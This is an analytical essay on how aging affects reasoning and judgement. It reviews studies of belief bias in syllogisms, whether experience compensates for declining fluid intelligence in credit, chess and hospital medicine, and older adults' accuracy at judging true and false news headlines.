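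| **Invalid** | All fruit grows on plants. Lemons grow on plants. So lemons are fruit. | All fruit grows on plants. Leaves grow on plants. So leaves are fruit. |

The argument that lemons are sweet is valid, because lemons would have to be sweet if all fruit were. Its first premise is false, and so is its conclusion. The argument that lemons are fruit reaches a true conclusion but is invalid, because many things that grow on plants are not fruit. The argument about leaves has the same flaw, which is easier to see because nobody believes the conclusion.

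Someone who ignores logic and goes by belief will get the problems about lemons growing on plants and about leaves right, and the other two wrong. Researchers therefore compare problems where logic and belief agree with problems where they conflict.

### A very large age difference

In *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults*, Ding and colleagues (2020) gave 24 syllogisms to 45 adults aged 60 to 78 and 48 adults aged 18 to 25 in China, with no time limit. They replaced the term that the two premises share with the letter A, as in "some birds are A", so that the premises themselves were neither believable nor unbelievable. The percentages of correct answers were:

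| Kind of syllogism | Older adults | Younger adults |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 96% | 92% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 96% | 81% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 24% | 89% |
| Invalid, believable | 19% | 76% |

When logic and belief agreed, the older adults were right 96% of the time and the younger adults 87%. When logic and belief conflicted, the older adults were right 22% of the time and the younger adults 83%. Guessing would give 50%, so the older adults were mostly giving the answer that belief suggested rather than answering at random.

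The same figures show how often people accepted each kind of conclusion. The older adults accepted about 89% of believable conclusions and 14% of unbelievable ones, a gap of about 75 percentage points. The younger adults accepted 58% and 54%. (The paper's own "belief index" shows no significant age difference, but its values match a calculation from correct answers instead of acceptances, so it doesn't measure belief bias.)

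A gap of only four points is surprising, because young adults usually show clear belief bias. The older group's answers are also unusual. According to *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, belief normally has more influence on invalid arguments than on valid ones. In the older group it had almost equal influence on both, as we would expect if many of them were not checking the logic at all. Some may have thought they were being asked whether the conclusion was true. Everyone had to get two practice problems right first, but that is a weak safeguard against this misunderstanding.

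The published paper also contains an error that could in principle reverse the result. Its table of examples swaps the two conflict syllogisms. The one labelled valid and unbelievable has the premises "no birds are A" and "some A are sparrows", and its conclusion, "some birds are not sparrows", is obviously true but does not follow from them.

If the researchers made the same mistake when scoring, they counted all right answers to conflict problems as wrong and all wrong answers as right. The true scores would then be about 78% for the older adults and 17% for the younger ones, so the younger adults would be the ones judging arguments by whether they believed the conclusion.

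The scoring is unlikely to have been reversed. People with better working memory scored higher on the conflict problems, so reversed scoring would mean that better working memory goes with more belief bias. That would not fit with De Neys's finding, in *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, that burdening people with a second task made their reasoning worse only when belief and logic conflicted. Reversed scores would also contradict the other studies of age and belief bias, so the mistake is probably only in the table.

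### What explains the difference?

The older participants scored lower on working memory and on need for cognition, and together these accounted for about half of the age difference on the conflict problems. De Neys's experiment makes the role of working memory plausible. The evidence on need for cognition is weaker, since larger samples show little decline in it with age. Participants also filled in that questionnaire after the 24 syllogisms, and those who had struggled with them may have reported liking complex problems less than they usually would.

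Age group accounted for 73% of the variation in conflict scores before adjustment for education, and 29% after it. The older participants averaged 9.8 years of schooling. They were about 64 on average, so many were children or teenagers when the Cultural Revolution disrupted Chinese schools from 1966. If most of the better-educated participants were also young, no adjustment can fully separate age from education, so even the 29% figure may be too high or too low.

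The sample was small, but a difference of 61 points is too large to be due to chance. A bigger problem is that declining fluid intelligence can't fully explain it. The two groups were more than two SDs apart on the conflict problems. At Kaufman's rate of five IQ points a decade from the mid-forties, people would lose about ten points, or two-thirds of an SD, by age 64. Schooling, or a different understanding of the task, probably accounts for much of the rest.

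### Do other studies agree?

Earlier studies mostly point the same way. *Working Memory and Bias in Reasoning Across the Life Span* (Gilinsky and Judd, 1994) tested 278 people aged 19 to 96, rather than comparing only the youngest adults with the oldest. Adjusting for working memory and vocabulary removed only part of the age differences in reasoning, and conflict between belief and logic was associated with some of the rest. Participants also tended to accept invalid arguments about abstract content, on which they had no prior beliefs, so belief bias can't explain every error on a syllogism.

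De Neys and Van Gelder compared children, younger adults and older adults in 2009. According to Ding and colleagues, older adults did worse than younger adults on problems where belief and logic conflicted, and about as well on problems where belief and logic agreed. Children also did worse than young adults on the conflict problems. De Neys and Van Gelder's explanation is that people have to hold back their beliefs to solve the conflict problems, and that this ability improves in childhood and declines in old age.

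*Neural Mechanisms for Dual-Process Reasoning*, by Tsujii and Sakatani, describes a 2010 experiment in which Tsujii and colleagues compared two groups with average ages of 21.5 and 68.5. Both groups showed belief bias, and the older group showed more. The researchers used near-infrared light to measure activity in the inferior frontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that helps people hold back responses. Younger adults used mainly the right side, while older adults used both sides about equally.

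Older adults with more activity on either side reasoned more accurately, which suggests the extra activity helped. Ziaei, Bonyadi and Reutens (2021), in *Age-related differences in structural and functional prefrontal networks*, likewise found that older adults, but not younger ones, engaged a large network of frontal regions while judging conclusions. If these researchers are right that the activity reflects an attempt to overcome belief, at least some older people show belief bias despite trying to avoid it.

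The best evidence on the size of the age difference comes from a Canadian study, Prowse Turner's *An Investigation of the Effects of Normal Aging on Reasoning Ability* (2012), which compared 72 younger adults (average age 25) with 72 older adults (average age 80). The groups had similar verbal ability, but the older adults averaged 14 years of education and the younger adults 16. The older adults were about 30 points less accurate than the younger adults when belief and logic conflicted, and equally accurate when the two agreed. The older adults' acceptance rate was 45 points higher for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, compared with a 16-point difference for the younger adults.

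Prowse Turner also included conclusions about which people had no prior belief. On these, the older adults were only about 6.5 points behind, which suggests that belief causes most of their difficulty with the conflict problems. However, both groups said "yes" to most of these neutral problems, and average accuracy was only 60%, so the problems may have been too hard to show a real difference in logical ability.

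The 30-point gap is about 1.2 SDs. A fluid intelligence decline of five IQ points a decade from 45 to 80 comes to 17.5 points, also about 1.2 SDs. The decline is therefore large enough to be a plausible cause of belief bias, though the match doesn't prove that it is one. Education, verbal ability, thinking style, working memory, processing speed and the ability to ignore distractions together accounted for 74% of the age-related variation in conflict scores. Processing speed was the strongest of these, even though participants could take as long as they liked.

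A later experiment fits this pattern less well. In *Role of the Hippocampus During Logical Reasoning and Belief Bias in Aging*, Ziaei, Bonyadi and Reutens (2020) tested 29 younger and 30 older Australians; the older group had at least as much education. Their main analysis compared arguments with believable and unbelievable premises. Older adults correctly rejected 77% of the bad arguments when the premise was believable and 86% when it was unbelievable, while younger adults rejected 93% and 98%. The older adults were therefore worse at spotting bad arguments, but the believability of the premise made about as much difference to both groups.

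This does not directly contradict the other studies, because belief in a premise and belief in a conclusion may work differently. The younger adults also scored so close to 100% that unbelievable premises could hardly have helped them more. But the experiment suggests that some of older people's trouble with arguments is a general difficulty, separate from belief.

All of these studies were cross-sectional. Schools teach people to answer questions based on assumptions they would otherwise reject, such as a train that never slows down, and people now in their seventies and eighties had less of this teaching on average. A cohort effect may therefore explain part of the age difference, even in Canada.

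### Taking someone else's point of view

Older people may be able to judge arguments somewhat better than they usually do. Prowse Turner gave participants statements supposedly taken from a newspaper and asked first what they themselves believed followed, then what followed according to the writer. On conflict problems, this change raised older adults' accuracy from 28% to 37%, while younger adults stayed at about 50%. The gap between the groups fell by half.

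The improvement was modest, since guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. The question about the writer always came second, so the older adults may have benefited from a second look. But younger adults had the same second look and did not improve, and they got worse on problems where logic and belief agreed. Asking "what is this person claiming, and does it follow?" may therefore help older people in particular to separate an argument from their opinion of its conclusion.

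### How belief bias affects the truth of beliefs

People can get a syllogism wrong without holding a false belief about the world. Someone who rejects a valid argument because it concludes that lemons are sweet has made a logical mistake but is still right about lemons.

The premises of an invalid argument can also be good evidence for its conclusion. Suppose we argue that the street gets wet whenever it rains, and the street is wet, so it has rained. This is invalid because a burst pipe would also wet the street, but a wet street makes rain more likely. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, note that people may accept arguments of this form because the conclusion is probable, although the matching shortcut mentioned earlier could also explain why they accept them.

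Belief bias mainly preserves the beliefs a person already has, true or false, because it leads people to accept bad arguments for what they believe and reject good arguments against it. How much this harms their reliability depends on how many of those beliefs were true to begin with.

Relying on prior belief can even be the reasonable thing to do. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, gives:

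new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Here, the strength of an argument is how many times more likely you are to find it convincing if its conclusion is true than if it is false. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a herbal pill improves sleep, or odds of 1 to 9. You then read an argument that it does, and find it convincing. If you are good at checking arguments, you might be convinced by 75% of arguments for true claims and 25% of arguments for false ones. The strength is then 75/25, or 3. Multiplying your odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

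Someone who checks arguments less accurately might find 60% of arguments for true claims convincing and 40% of arguments for false ones. For this person, the same argument multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%. Moving to 25% would be a mistake for this person, even though stopping at 14% may look stubborn.

Prowse Turner also suggests that older people can rightly give less weight to evidence that contradicts their beliefs if those beliefs rest on more experience. In the example, they would start with more extreme odds, such as 1 to 30 instead of 1 to 9.

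Weaker checking still does harm, even if this defence is right. Suppose two people have opinions on many questions about gardening, two-thirds of each person's opinions are true, and both people hear each question argued from both sides. Judging by the arguments, the better checker picks the right side 75% of the time and the worse checker 60%. The better checker should therefore follow the arguments, while the worse checker should keep their old opinions and be right 67% of the time. That is better than the 60% they would get by following the arguments, but still worse than the better checker's 75%.

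### When relying on prior belief fails

If only half of the worse checker's opinions were true, following the arguments would be better, even at 60%. So experience justifies relying on a belief only if that experience was, and still is, good evidence for it. For example, doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and later found that this increases the risk of sudden death. A grandmother who raised four healthy children that way may feel very sure that it is safe, but such deaths are so rare that her experience was very unlikely to reveal the danger.

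People also go wrong if they count their prior belief twice. Suppose a man is 75% sure that a local politician is corrupt, which is odds of 3 to 1. He hears a new argument for this, accepts it because the conclusion sounds right, and triples the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Two more such arguments would make him almost 99% sure. But if he would have accepted any argument for that conclusion, accepting these gives him no new evidence, and he should still be 75% sure.

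When the conclusion was believable, the older adults in Ding and colleagues' experiment accepted invalid arguments almost as often as valid ones. They accepted 96% of the valid arguments and 81% of the invalid ones, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to accept an argument if it was valid. The younger adults accepted 92% and 24%, a ratio of nearly 4.

For unbelievable conclusions, the older adults accepted 24% of valid arguments and 4% of invalid ones, a ratio of 6, compared with about 5 for the younger adults. The 4% represents only about 11 answers, and the ratios concern whether the arguments were valid, not whether their conclusions were true. But they suggest that an older person's acceptance of an argument is weak evidence of its validity if they already believed the conclusion. If they found the conclusion hard to believe, their acceptance may be as good a sign of validity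 as a younger person's.

To discount arguments by the right amount, people also need to know how well they check them. In Prowse Turner's task about the newspaper writer, older adults were right 44% of the time and younger adults 57%, but their average confidence was almost the same, at 80% and 82%. Both groups were overconfident, the older group more so. People who don't realise they have become worse at checking arguments have no reason to give arguments less weight.

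Another of Prowse Turner's tasks casts doubt on whether older people's reliance on belief is a sensible use of prior odds. Participants read about a group of, for example, 996 women and 4 men, and then a description of one member that fitted a stereotype of men. The prior odds are 249 to 1 in favour of a woman, so the description would have to be 249 times as common among men as among women to make the two equally likely. When the numbers and the stereotype conflicted, older adults chose the more numerous group about 25 percentage points less often than younger adults did. People who gave the prior odds their proper weight would have chosen it more often.

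## Does experience make up for the decline?

A 30-year-old plumber who finds a radiator cold at the bottom may have to work out why. At 65, the same plumber has seen hundreds of radiators like it and knows the cause is probably sludge. By Kaufman's estimate, the plumber's fluid intelligence has fallen by about two-thirds of an SD since then, but diagnosing this fault now hardly requires it.

According to the compensation hypothesis, knowledge and experience make up for the loss of fluid intelligence, so older people's judgements stay about as good as before. People use it to make two claims. The claim about groups is that older people do as well as younger people on average because they know more. The claim about individuals is that knowledge makes up for the loss in the people who lose the most fluid intelligence. The evidence for the claim about groups is much better.

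### When to trust experienced intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied its successes, for example among fire commanders. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that an expert's intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the cues an expert can observe predict what will happen. The expert must also have had the chance to learn these regularities through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

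An anaesthetist's job meets both conditions fairly well. Bodies respond to a given drug in similar ways, and a wrong dose changes the patient's blood pressure or breathing within minutes, so an anaesthetist who treats 500 patients a year gets feedback on each of them.

A fund manager's job meets neither condition. Share prices already reflect most of what the public knows, so few cues predict them, and results depend too much on luck to give clear feedback. If a manager's choices beat the market by an average of one percentage point a year, and luck moves each year's result with an SD of eight points, the SD of the average result over *n* years is 8/√*n*. It would take 256 years for that to shrink to half a point, so that the manager's advantage stood out clearly. Forty years in the job should therefore improve an anaesthetist's intuitions a great deal and a fund manager's very little, although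 both may come to feel equally sure of them.

Old age makes these conditions harder to meet in some respects. The patterns people have learned can change, and an anaesthetist's feel for a drug is no use once hospitals stop stocking it. Many of the biggest decisions of later life, such as how to draw a pension or whether to move into a care home, come only once, so nobody gets to practise them. Credit card users, by contrast, get a bill every month that shows the cost of any mistake. We should therefore expect experience to help older people more with using credit than with deciding how to draw a pension, and most of the evidence that experience makes up for the decline is about credit.

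### Knowledge and credit scores

In 2013, Ye Li and colleagues compared more than 300 Americans in two age groups, 18 to 29 and 60 to 82. They tested fluid and crystallized intelligence and took four measures of economic decision-making:

- financial literacy
- debt literacy, which is knowledge of how borrowing works
- patience, meaning how willing people are to wait for a larger reward
- loss aversion, meaning how much more a loss matters to people than an equal gain

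The older group did at least as well as the younger group on all four measures. In Li and colleagues' statistical model, higher crystallized intelligence offset lower fluid intelligence on every measure except loss aversion.

Whether greater knowledge offsets lower fluid intelligence depends on the kind of decision. Suppose the older group is 1 SD lower in fluid intelligence and 0.8 SD higher in crystallized intelligence. If each SD of fluid intelligence adds 0.3 SD to financial literacy, and each SD of crystallized intelligence adds 0.4 SD, the older group loses 0.30 SD (1 × 0.3) and gains 0.32 SD (0.8 × 0.4), which leaves it 0.02 SD ahead. If the task depended more on fluid intelligence, so that each SD added 0.5 SD instead of 0.3, the same group would be 0.18 SD behind.

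Two of the four measures partly test knowledge, so it isn't surprising that people who know more did well on them. To get closer to real behaviour, Li and colleagues (2015) collected the credit reports of nearly 500 Americans aged 18 to 86 and tested their reasoning, general knowledge and financial knowledge. They concluded that people with lower fluid intelligence can still make good decisions in a particular field by drawing on their knowledge of it.

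A credit score reflects years of actual payments, so it is much better evidence of how well people make decisions than a hypothetical choice in a laboratory. But American credit scores also rise with the length of a person's borrowing history, so a 70-year-old will tend to score higher than a 25-year-old who behaves the same way. Older people may also find it easier to pay on time because they have paid off their mortgages. And both of Li and colleagues' studies were cross-sectional, so neither shows that anyone's knowledge grew as their reasoning declined.

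### Financial mistakes by age

In *The Age of Reason* (2009), the economists Sumit Agarwal, John Driscoll, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson used lenders' records of ten kinds of credit transaction to see who paid avoidable fees and interest. Borrowers made the fewest of these mistakes at about age 53, and both younger and older borrowers made more.

One of the ten was a trap in credit card offers. A card company lets new customers move debt from another card at a very low interest rate, but charges the normal rate on anything they buy with the new card. Their payments go towards the low-interest debt first. The best response is to move the debt and keep shopping with the old card. Some customers saw this at once, some worked it out after a month or more, and others never did. Middle-aged customers were the most likely to see it at once.

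Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because experience grows quickly at first and then more slowly, while analytic ability declines steadily. Suppose experience improves a person's decisions by 4 points a year at age 25, and that yearly gain halves every ten years, to 2 points at 35 and 1 point at 45. If declining fluid intelligence lowers the quality of decisions by 0.6 points every year, they keep improving until about age 52, when the gain from experience falls to 0.6. The best age would be 45 if the task relied more on reasoning, so that the yearly reduction was 1 point, and 65 if the reduction was only a quarter of a point.

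On this account, experience makes up for the decline only up to a certain age. In the example, a 70-year-old still has everything they learned by 52, but they get worse because each year's new experience no longer makes up for that year's loss.

The data are cross-sectional, so some of the differences between age groups may reflect when people were born, since those who were 75 in the early 2000s had grown up without credit cards. The averages for the oldest borrowers also include people with undiagnosed dementia. In *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) matched American credit reports to medical records and found more missed payments and lower credit scores years before the diagnosis. A small number of such people can raise the average substantially. For example, if 10% of 75-year-olds have an undiagnosed disorder and make five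 mistakes a year, while the other 90% make one, the average is 1.4. That looks like a 40% increase with age, even if the healthy 75-year-olds make no more mistakes than they did at 53.

Even so, a middle-aged peak also appears outside lenders' records. In *Decision Making Processes and Outcomes*, 176 people made two decisions in which expert panels had already ranked the options. On a scale from 2 to 16, middle-aged adults averaged 12.38 and older adults 9.50, a large difference of about 0.7 SD. Middle-aged adults also had more experience than the younger ones.

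Whether experience makes up for the decline also depends on what the decision requires. *The effects of normal aging on multiple aspects of financial decision-making* tested eight aspects of handling money in people aged 18 to 87. Basic financial competence, meaning the knowledge and ability people need for ordinary transactions, did not differ with age and had little or no relation to cognitive test scores. Older people did worse when they had to apply decision rules. We would expect this pattern if people do routine transactions from memory, although a basic test may also be too easy to reveal a moderate decline.

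### Decision-making competence

Researchers who study decision-making competence make the same distinction more sharply. They think people need certain general skills whatever they are deciding. *The Network Structure of Decision-Making Competence in Chinese Adults* lists these as judging how likely things are, judging how much outcomes matter, combining the two, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Tests of these skills seem to measure something that matters in life, because people who score lower report more bad outcomes from their own decisions (*Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*).

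Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2012) gave a set of these tests to 360 adults aged 18 to 88. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Abilities and the Decision-Making Process* reports that older people were worse at resisting framing and applying decision rules, and that lower cognitive ability accounted for both differences. The other tests did not show the same decline.

Experience can't help much with some tasks, such as applying decision rules. A typical question describes several products, with ratings for each feature, and a shopper who wants, say, the highest sound quality among those that score at least 3 for reliability. Participants have to say which product this shopper would choose. Their own shopping experience and preferences make no difference, because the question supplies the rule and all the facts. In another of the tests, participants have to recognise what most people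 their age think is acceptable, which relies much more on having lived among them.

Older people's scores depend partly on which tests the researchers include. Older people will look less competent on a set of four reasoning puzzles and two questions about social life than on a set of two puzzles and four such questions. Neither total measures how good their decisions are in a domain that the tests leave out.

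### Chess over the life course

Chess players should be in a close to ideal position to make up for decline with experience. The rules don't change, a game gives a clear result within hours, and players can go back over their mistakes. Researchers can also measure the quality of play precisely.

In *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) compared professional chess players' moves with the best move according to a chess engine, a program that plays better than any human. This means games from 1900 and 2010 are judged by the same standard, and a player's score doesn't depend on whether the opponent blundered. According to Scimex, the data covered more than 1.6 million moves in over 24,000 games between 1890 and 2014. Many players appear at several ages, so the researchers could compare them with their younger selves.

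According to ChessBase's summary in *Chess and scientific research*, chess performance followed a hump over the life course, rising until about 35 and then stagnating. If experience could keep outpacing the decline anywhere, we would expect it to do so in chess, but from the mid-thirties it apparently doesn't. Still, if a player thinks more slowly at 55 than at 35 but plays nearly as well, experience is presumably helping a good deal.

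The hump also moved towards younger ages over the 125 years, which Strittmatter and colleagues attribute to players born later reaching their best play earlier. They suggest that these players had more experience, perhaps because computers have changed how people train. ScienceAlert adds that performance rose sharply in the 1990s, when computer chess became popular. A 20-year-old who has played online since the age of six may have played more games than a 50-year-old professional had in 1950.

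Faster learning weakens the link between age and experience that the compensation hypothesis depends on. Older people's advantage comes from having had more time to learn. In any field where people can now learn faster, young people catch up sooner, so older people have a smaller lead in knowledge to offset their slower reasoning.

The players were all professionals, and ScienceAlert describes them as probably an upper limit for what people can do. Professionals who get much worse tend to stop competing, so the later part of the curve may be too flat.

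### Doctors' age and patients' deaths

In medicine, poor judgement leads to deaths, which researchers can count using hospital records. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, studied 736,537 hospital admissions from 2011 to 2014, all of patients aged 65 and over. The patients' 18,854 doctors were hospitalists, who treat only hospital patients and usually work scheduled shifts.

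The shifts are what make the study useful. If older doctors got sicker patients, more of their patients would die however good the doctors were. But within a hospital, which hospitalist a patient gets depends mostly on who is on duty, so the allocation is close to random. Tsugawa and colleagues compared doctors in the same hospital and confirmed that their patients were similar. After adjustment, these were the shares of patients who died within 30 days of admission:

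| Doctor's age | Patients who died |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% |
| 40 to 49 | 11.1% |
| 50 to 59 | 11.3% |
| 60 and over | 12.1% |

The death rate was 1.3 percentage points higher among patients of the oldest doctors than among patients of the youngest, or one extra death for every 77 patients. It rose slowly with the doctor's age before 60 and much more steeply after that. Hospital readmission rates did not depend on the doctor's age.

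Tsugawa and colleagues found that the link between a doctor's age and patients' deaths depended on how many patients the doctor treated. Among doctors with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, each additional ten years of age raised a patient's odds of death by 19%, which would take an 11% death rate to about 12.8%. Among those with between about 90 and 200 admissions, the odds rose by 6%, which would take 11% to 11.6%. Among those with more than 200, there was no clear increase. The estimate was a 1% rise, with a confidence interval from a 1% fall to a 3% rise, so any real effect of age in this group is probably small. Their patients also had the lowest death rate overall.

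This looks like strong evidence that experience helps, as long as people keep it up. All of the older doctors had years of practice, but only those who still saw patients constantly did as well as their younger colleagues. That fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since a busy hospitalist gets far more feedback, which also brings the doctor up to date when treatments change. It also resembles Hanushek and colleagues' finding that literacy and numeracy held up best among people who used them often.

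Declining fluid intelligence is only one possible reason the less busy doctors did worse with age. Hospital medicine became a specialty in the 1990s, so many of the oldest doctors had trained for a different kind of work. Tsugawa and colleagues say their findings might just as likely reflect this cohort effect as any decline with age. If so, today's young hospitalists may never show the same pattern.

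### How selection can look like compensation

Tsugawa and colleagues note that the result for busy doctors has another possible explanation. Doctors whose skills are declining may choose to leave busy posts, or their colleagues may encourage them to.

In the real data, older doctors do clearly worse on quiet wards, but age has no visible effect on busy ones. This pattern can appear even if constant practice does not protect doctors' skills. For example, the doctors in a group might each lose 11% of their patients at age 50. By 65, half of them still lose 11%, and the other half lose 13%. If everyone in the worse half has moved to a quieter post, the older doctors on the busy wards will still have a death rate of 11%. A researcher who looks only at those wards will find no effect of age and may wrongly conclude that practice has protected the doctors' skills.

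This kind of selection affects most evidence from working life. *Job Crafting*, on how older workers adapt their jobs, notes that research has found no significant negative relationship between age and job performance. It suggests that knowledge compensates for lost fluid intelligence, and that older workers may also be more conscientious or try harder. But people who can no longer do a job well are more likely to retire, change jobs or be dismissed, so those who remain at 65 tend to be the ones who can still do it.

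To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow everyone, including the people who leave. They could also look for cases in which people's amount of practice changed for a reason unrelated to their skill. For example, a hospital might close a ward, leaving its doctors with half as many patients. If those patients later do worse than those of similar doctors elsewhere, practice probably matters.

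A surgeon with shaky hands stops operating, but still has opinions about politics and still has to decide whether to believe a caller who says he is from the bank. Because people can leave a job when their abilities decline, evidence from those still at work is likely to make older people's judgement look better than it is in the population as a whole, even if it describes older workers correctly.

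### People who lose more also gain less

Studies that follow the same individuals can test whether the people who decline most also gain the most knowledge. The Max Planck Society's *People with less memory loss in old age gain more knowledge* describes how a team led by Tucker-Drob did this in 2022 with two long-running studies. One, in Virginia, tested 5,566 people aged 18 to 99 up to eight times. The other, Betula in Sweden, tested 3,320 people aged 25 to 95 up to four times. Both followed people for up to 18 years.

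In both studies, changes in fluid and crystallized abilities had a very high positive correlation. People whose fluid ability hardly declined gained a lot of knowledge, and the gains were smaller the more fluid ability people lost. An earlier meta-analysis of 22 data sets, covering more than 30,000 people, found that on average 60% of the variation in people's rates of change was common to the abilities tested. The share rose with age, from about 45% at 35 to about 70% at 85. If one common factor accounts for 60% of the variation in how each of two abilities changes, the changes will correlate at about 0.6.

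At first this seems to contradict the basic fact that fluid intelligence falls with age while knowledge rises. How can two things that move in opposite directions be positively correlated? The answer is that the average trend and the correlation measure different things. Here are three invented people and how their scores change over ten years:

| | Fluid intelligence | Knowledge | Sum of the two |
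|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | −2 | +7 | +5 |
| Tom | −5 | +4 | −1 |
| Joan | −8 | +1 | −7 |
| Average | −5 | +4 | −1 |

On average, fluid intelligence falls by 5 points and knowledge rises by 4. But Maria's changes are both better than average and Joan's are both worse, so the changes are positively correlated (perfectly, in this case). If the people who lost the most fluid intelligence gained the most knowledge, Joan would have the 7-point gain and Maria the 1-point gain, and the correlation would be negative.

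The average gain in knowledge makes up for four-fifths of the average loss, but the proportion varies from person to person. Tom gets back four-fifths of what he loses, Maria gains more than three times what she loses, and Joan gets back only an eighth. Ulman Lindenberger, one of the researchers, says that the finding "places tighter limits on the compensatory power of knowledge than previously believed".

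The correlation has at least two possible explanations. Something that harms the whole brain, such as poor circulation, could slow learning and weaken reasoning at the same time. Or the loss of fluid intelligence could itself make it harder to learn, as Cattell's theory implies. Either way, someone whose reasoning is failing can't count on new learning to make up for it.

However, the finding is about changes in knowledge, and a 75-year-old learned most of what they know long ago. A pharmacist whose memory has begun to fade may learn little about new medicines and still know far more about the old ones than most people do. Joan may also have started with much more knowledge than Maria. The correlation is a reason to doubt that new learning in old age makes up for the decline, so it matters most in fields where the facts keep changing. Such studies also mainly measure vocabulary and general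 information, which may change differently from a plumber's or a nurse's working knowledge.

Another longitudinal study suggests that existing knowledge isn't always enough to make up for cognitive decline. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* followed 420 older people without dementia, testing their cognition yearly for an average of five and a half years and then testing their decision-making. Those whose cognition had declined faster made poorer decisions, after adjustment for age, sex, education and starting level of cognition. The average decline was slow, at 0.015 units a year, but people varied widely. Someone declining one SD faster than average would lose 0.45 units in ten years, which is as large as the SD of the group's starting scores.

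The study tested decision-making only once, so it can't show that anyone's decisions got worse. The word "consequence" in its title is therefore too strong. Some participants may also have been in the early stages of an undiagnosed disease. Still, if experience fully made up for cognitive decline, the people who had declined fastest should have decided about as well as the rest.

### Does overall functioning peak at 55 to 60?

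In a much more encouraging study that received wide attention in 2025, the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski combined 16 psychological traits into a single index and found that overall functioning peaks between 55 and 60. *Worried about turning 60?* (Gignac, 2025) reports that the index begins to fall at around 65 and falls faster after 75. Gignac suggests that this helps explain why people in their fifties and early sixties often hold the most demanding positions in business and politics.

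The traits include reasoning, memory span, processing speed, knowledge, emotional intelligence and five broad personality traits. Conscientiousness peaks at about 65 and emotional stability at about 75, while resistance to cognitive biases may improve into the seventies or even eighties. Healzer explains in *Fluid v. Crystalized Intelligence* that the researchers took the age trends from ten published studies, put them on a common scale, and weighted each trait by its importance for real-world functioning.

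The combined score depends heavily on the weights. The table below uses invented scores for three traits, on a scale with an average of 50 and an SD of 10. The last three rows combine the same scores in different ways.

| | Age 25 | Age 55 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 57 | 50 | 38 |
| Knowledge | 42 | 54 | 50 |
| Emotional stability | 44 | 51 | 56 |
| Equal weights | 47.7 | **51.7** | 48.0 |
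| 70% reasoning, 20% knowledge, 10% stability | **52.7** | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| 10% reasoning, 20% knowledge, 70% stability | 44.9 | 51.5 | **53.0** |

If we weight all the scores equally, the best age is 55. The same scores give a best age of 25 if reasoning counts for most and 75 if emotional stability does. The age at which people function best therefore depends on what we count as functioning well, and we can't decide that from the data alone.

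Gignac and Zajenkowski tried two sets of weights. One gave most of the weight to intelligence and the main personality traits, and the other spread it over a wider range of measures, including moral reasoning and financial literacy. The peak was at 55 to 60 with both, but the comparison between young and old depended on the weights. Older adults scored well below young adults with the first set and about the same with the second.

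Adding up traits also assumes that a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. That may be reasonable for a manager, who can be patient with staff and leave the spreadsheets to others, but it is much less reasonable for a particular belief. Emotional stability may keep a person from panicking over a pension offer, but it will not otherwise help them work out whether the offer is a bad deal. A kind and conscientious person can still be wrong about a drug's side effects. For beliefs, the weights would have to depend on the subject, with knowledge counting most on familiar matters and reasoning on new ones.

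The index combines average trends from separate studies of different people, so its typical 57-year-old is a composite. If fluid and crystallized abilities change together, as the Virginia and Betula studies found, many real 57-year-olds will be well above or well below the curve on both. Gignac himself says that employers should assess people's actual abilities instead of making assumptions from their age. Leaders tend to be in their fifties and sixties, but this is weak support for the index because it takes decades to get promoted to the top of a large organisation, whatever happens to a person's judgement.

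## Are older people's factual beliefs less accurate?

Choices, arguments and credit records are only indirect evidence of how accurate people's beliefs are. A more direct test is to show people true and false claims and ask which they believe. Researchers have mostly done this with news headlines, because fact-checkers have already identified some false ones.

### Discernment and response tendency

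Discernment is how well a person can tell true claims from false ones. Response tendency is how readily they answer "true" or "false" in general, whatever the claim. Suppose Ruth and Sam each judge 50 true headlines and 50 false ones:

| | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines judged "true" | 30 | 40 |
| False headlines judged "true" | 10 | 20 |
| Total right answers | 70 | 70 |

Ruth and Sam both accept true headlines 40 percentage points more often than false ones, so their discernment is the same. But Ruth tends to answer "false" and Sam tends to answer "true". Ruth is better at recognising false headlines than true ones, which *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of such experiments, calls a scepticism bias. A researcher who used only the false headlines would score Ruth at 80% and Sam at 60%, and might conclude that Sam is gullible.

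Which tendency is better depends on how much of what people read is true. Most of the news people see is true, as *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* points out. If Ruth and Sam each read 90 true stories and 10 false ones, Ruth would judge 62 correctly and Sam 78, because Ruth would reject 36 of the true stories. So someone who leans towards judging stories false can look discerning in an experiment and still have less accurate beliefs in everyday life.

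### How well do older people judge headlines?

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled individual answers from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people aged 18 to 88 made 256,337 judgements and were right 68% of the time. Older participants were better at telling true from false, and were also more inclined to answer "false".

In Sultan and colleagues' statistical model, age had a coefficient of 0.38 for discernment, compared with 0.66 for scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Age's coefficient for response tendency was -0.19, where negative numbers mean leaning towards "false". Half of the discernment effect (0.19) makes people readier to accept true headlines, and the other half makes them readier to reject false ones. The lean towards "false" exactly cancels the first half and adds to the second, so in this model older people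 accept true headlines as readily as younger people do and reject false ones more readily.

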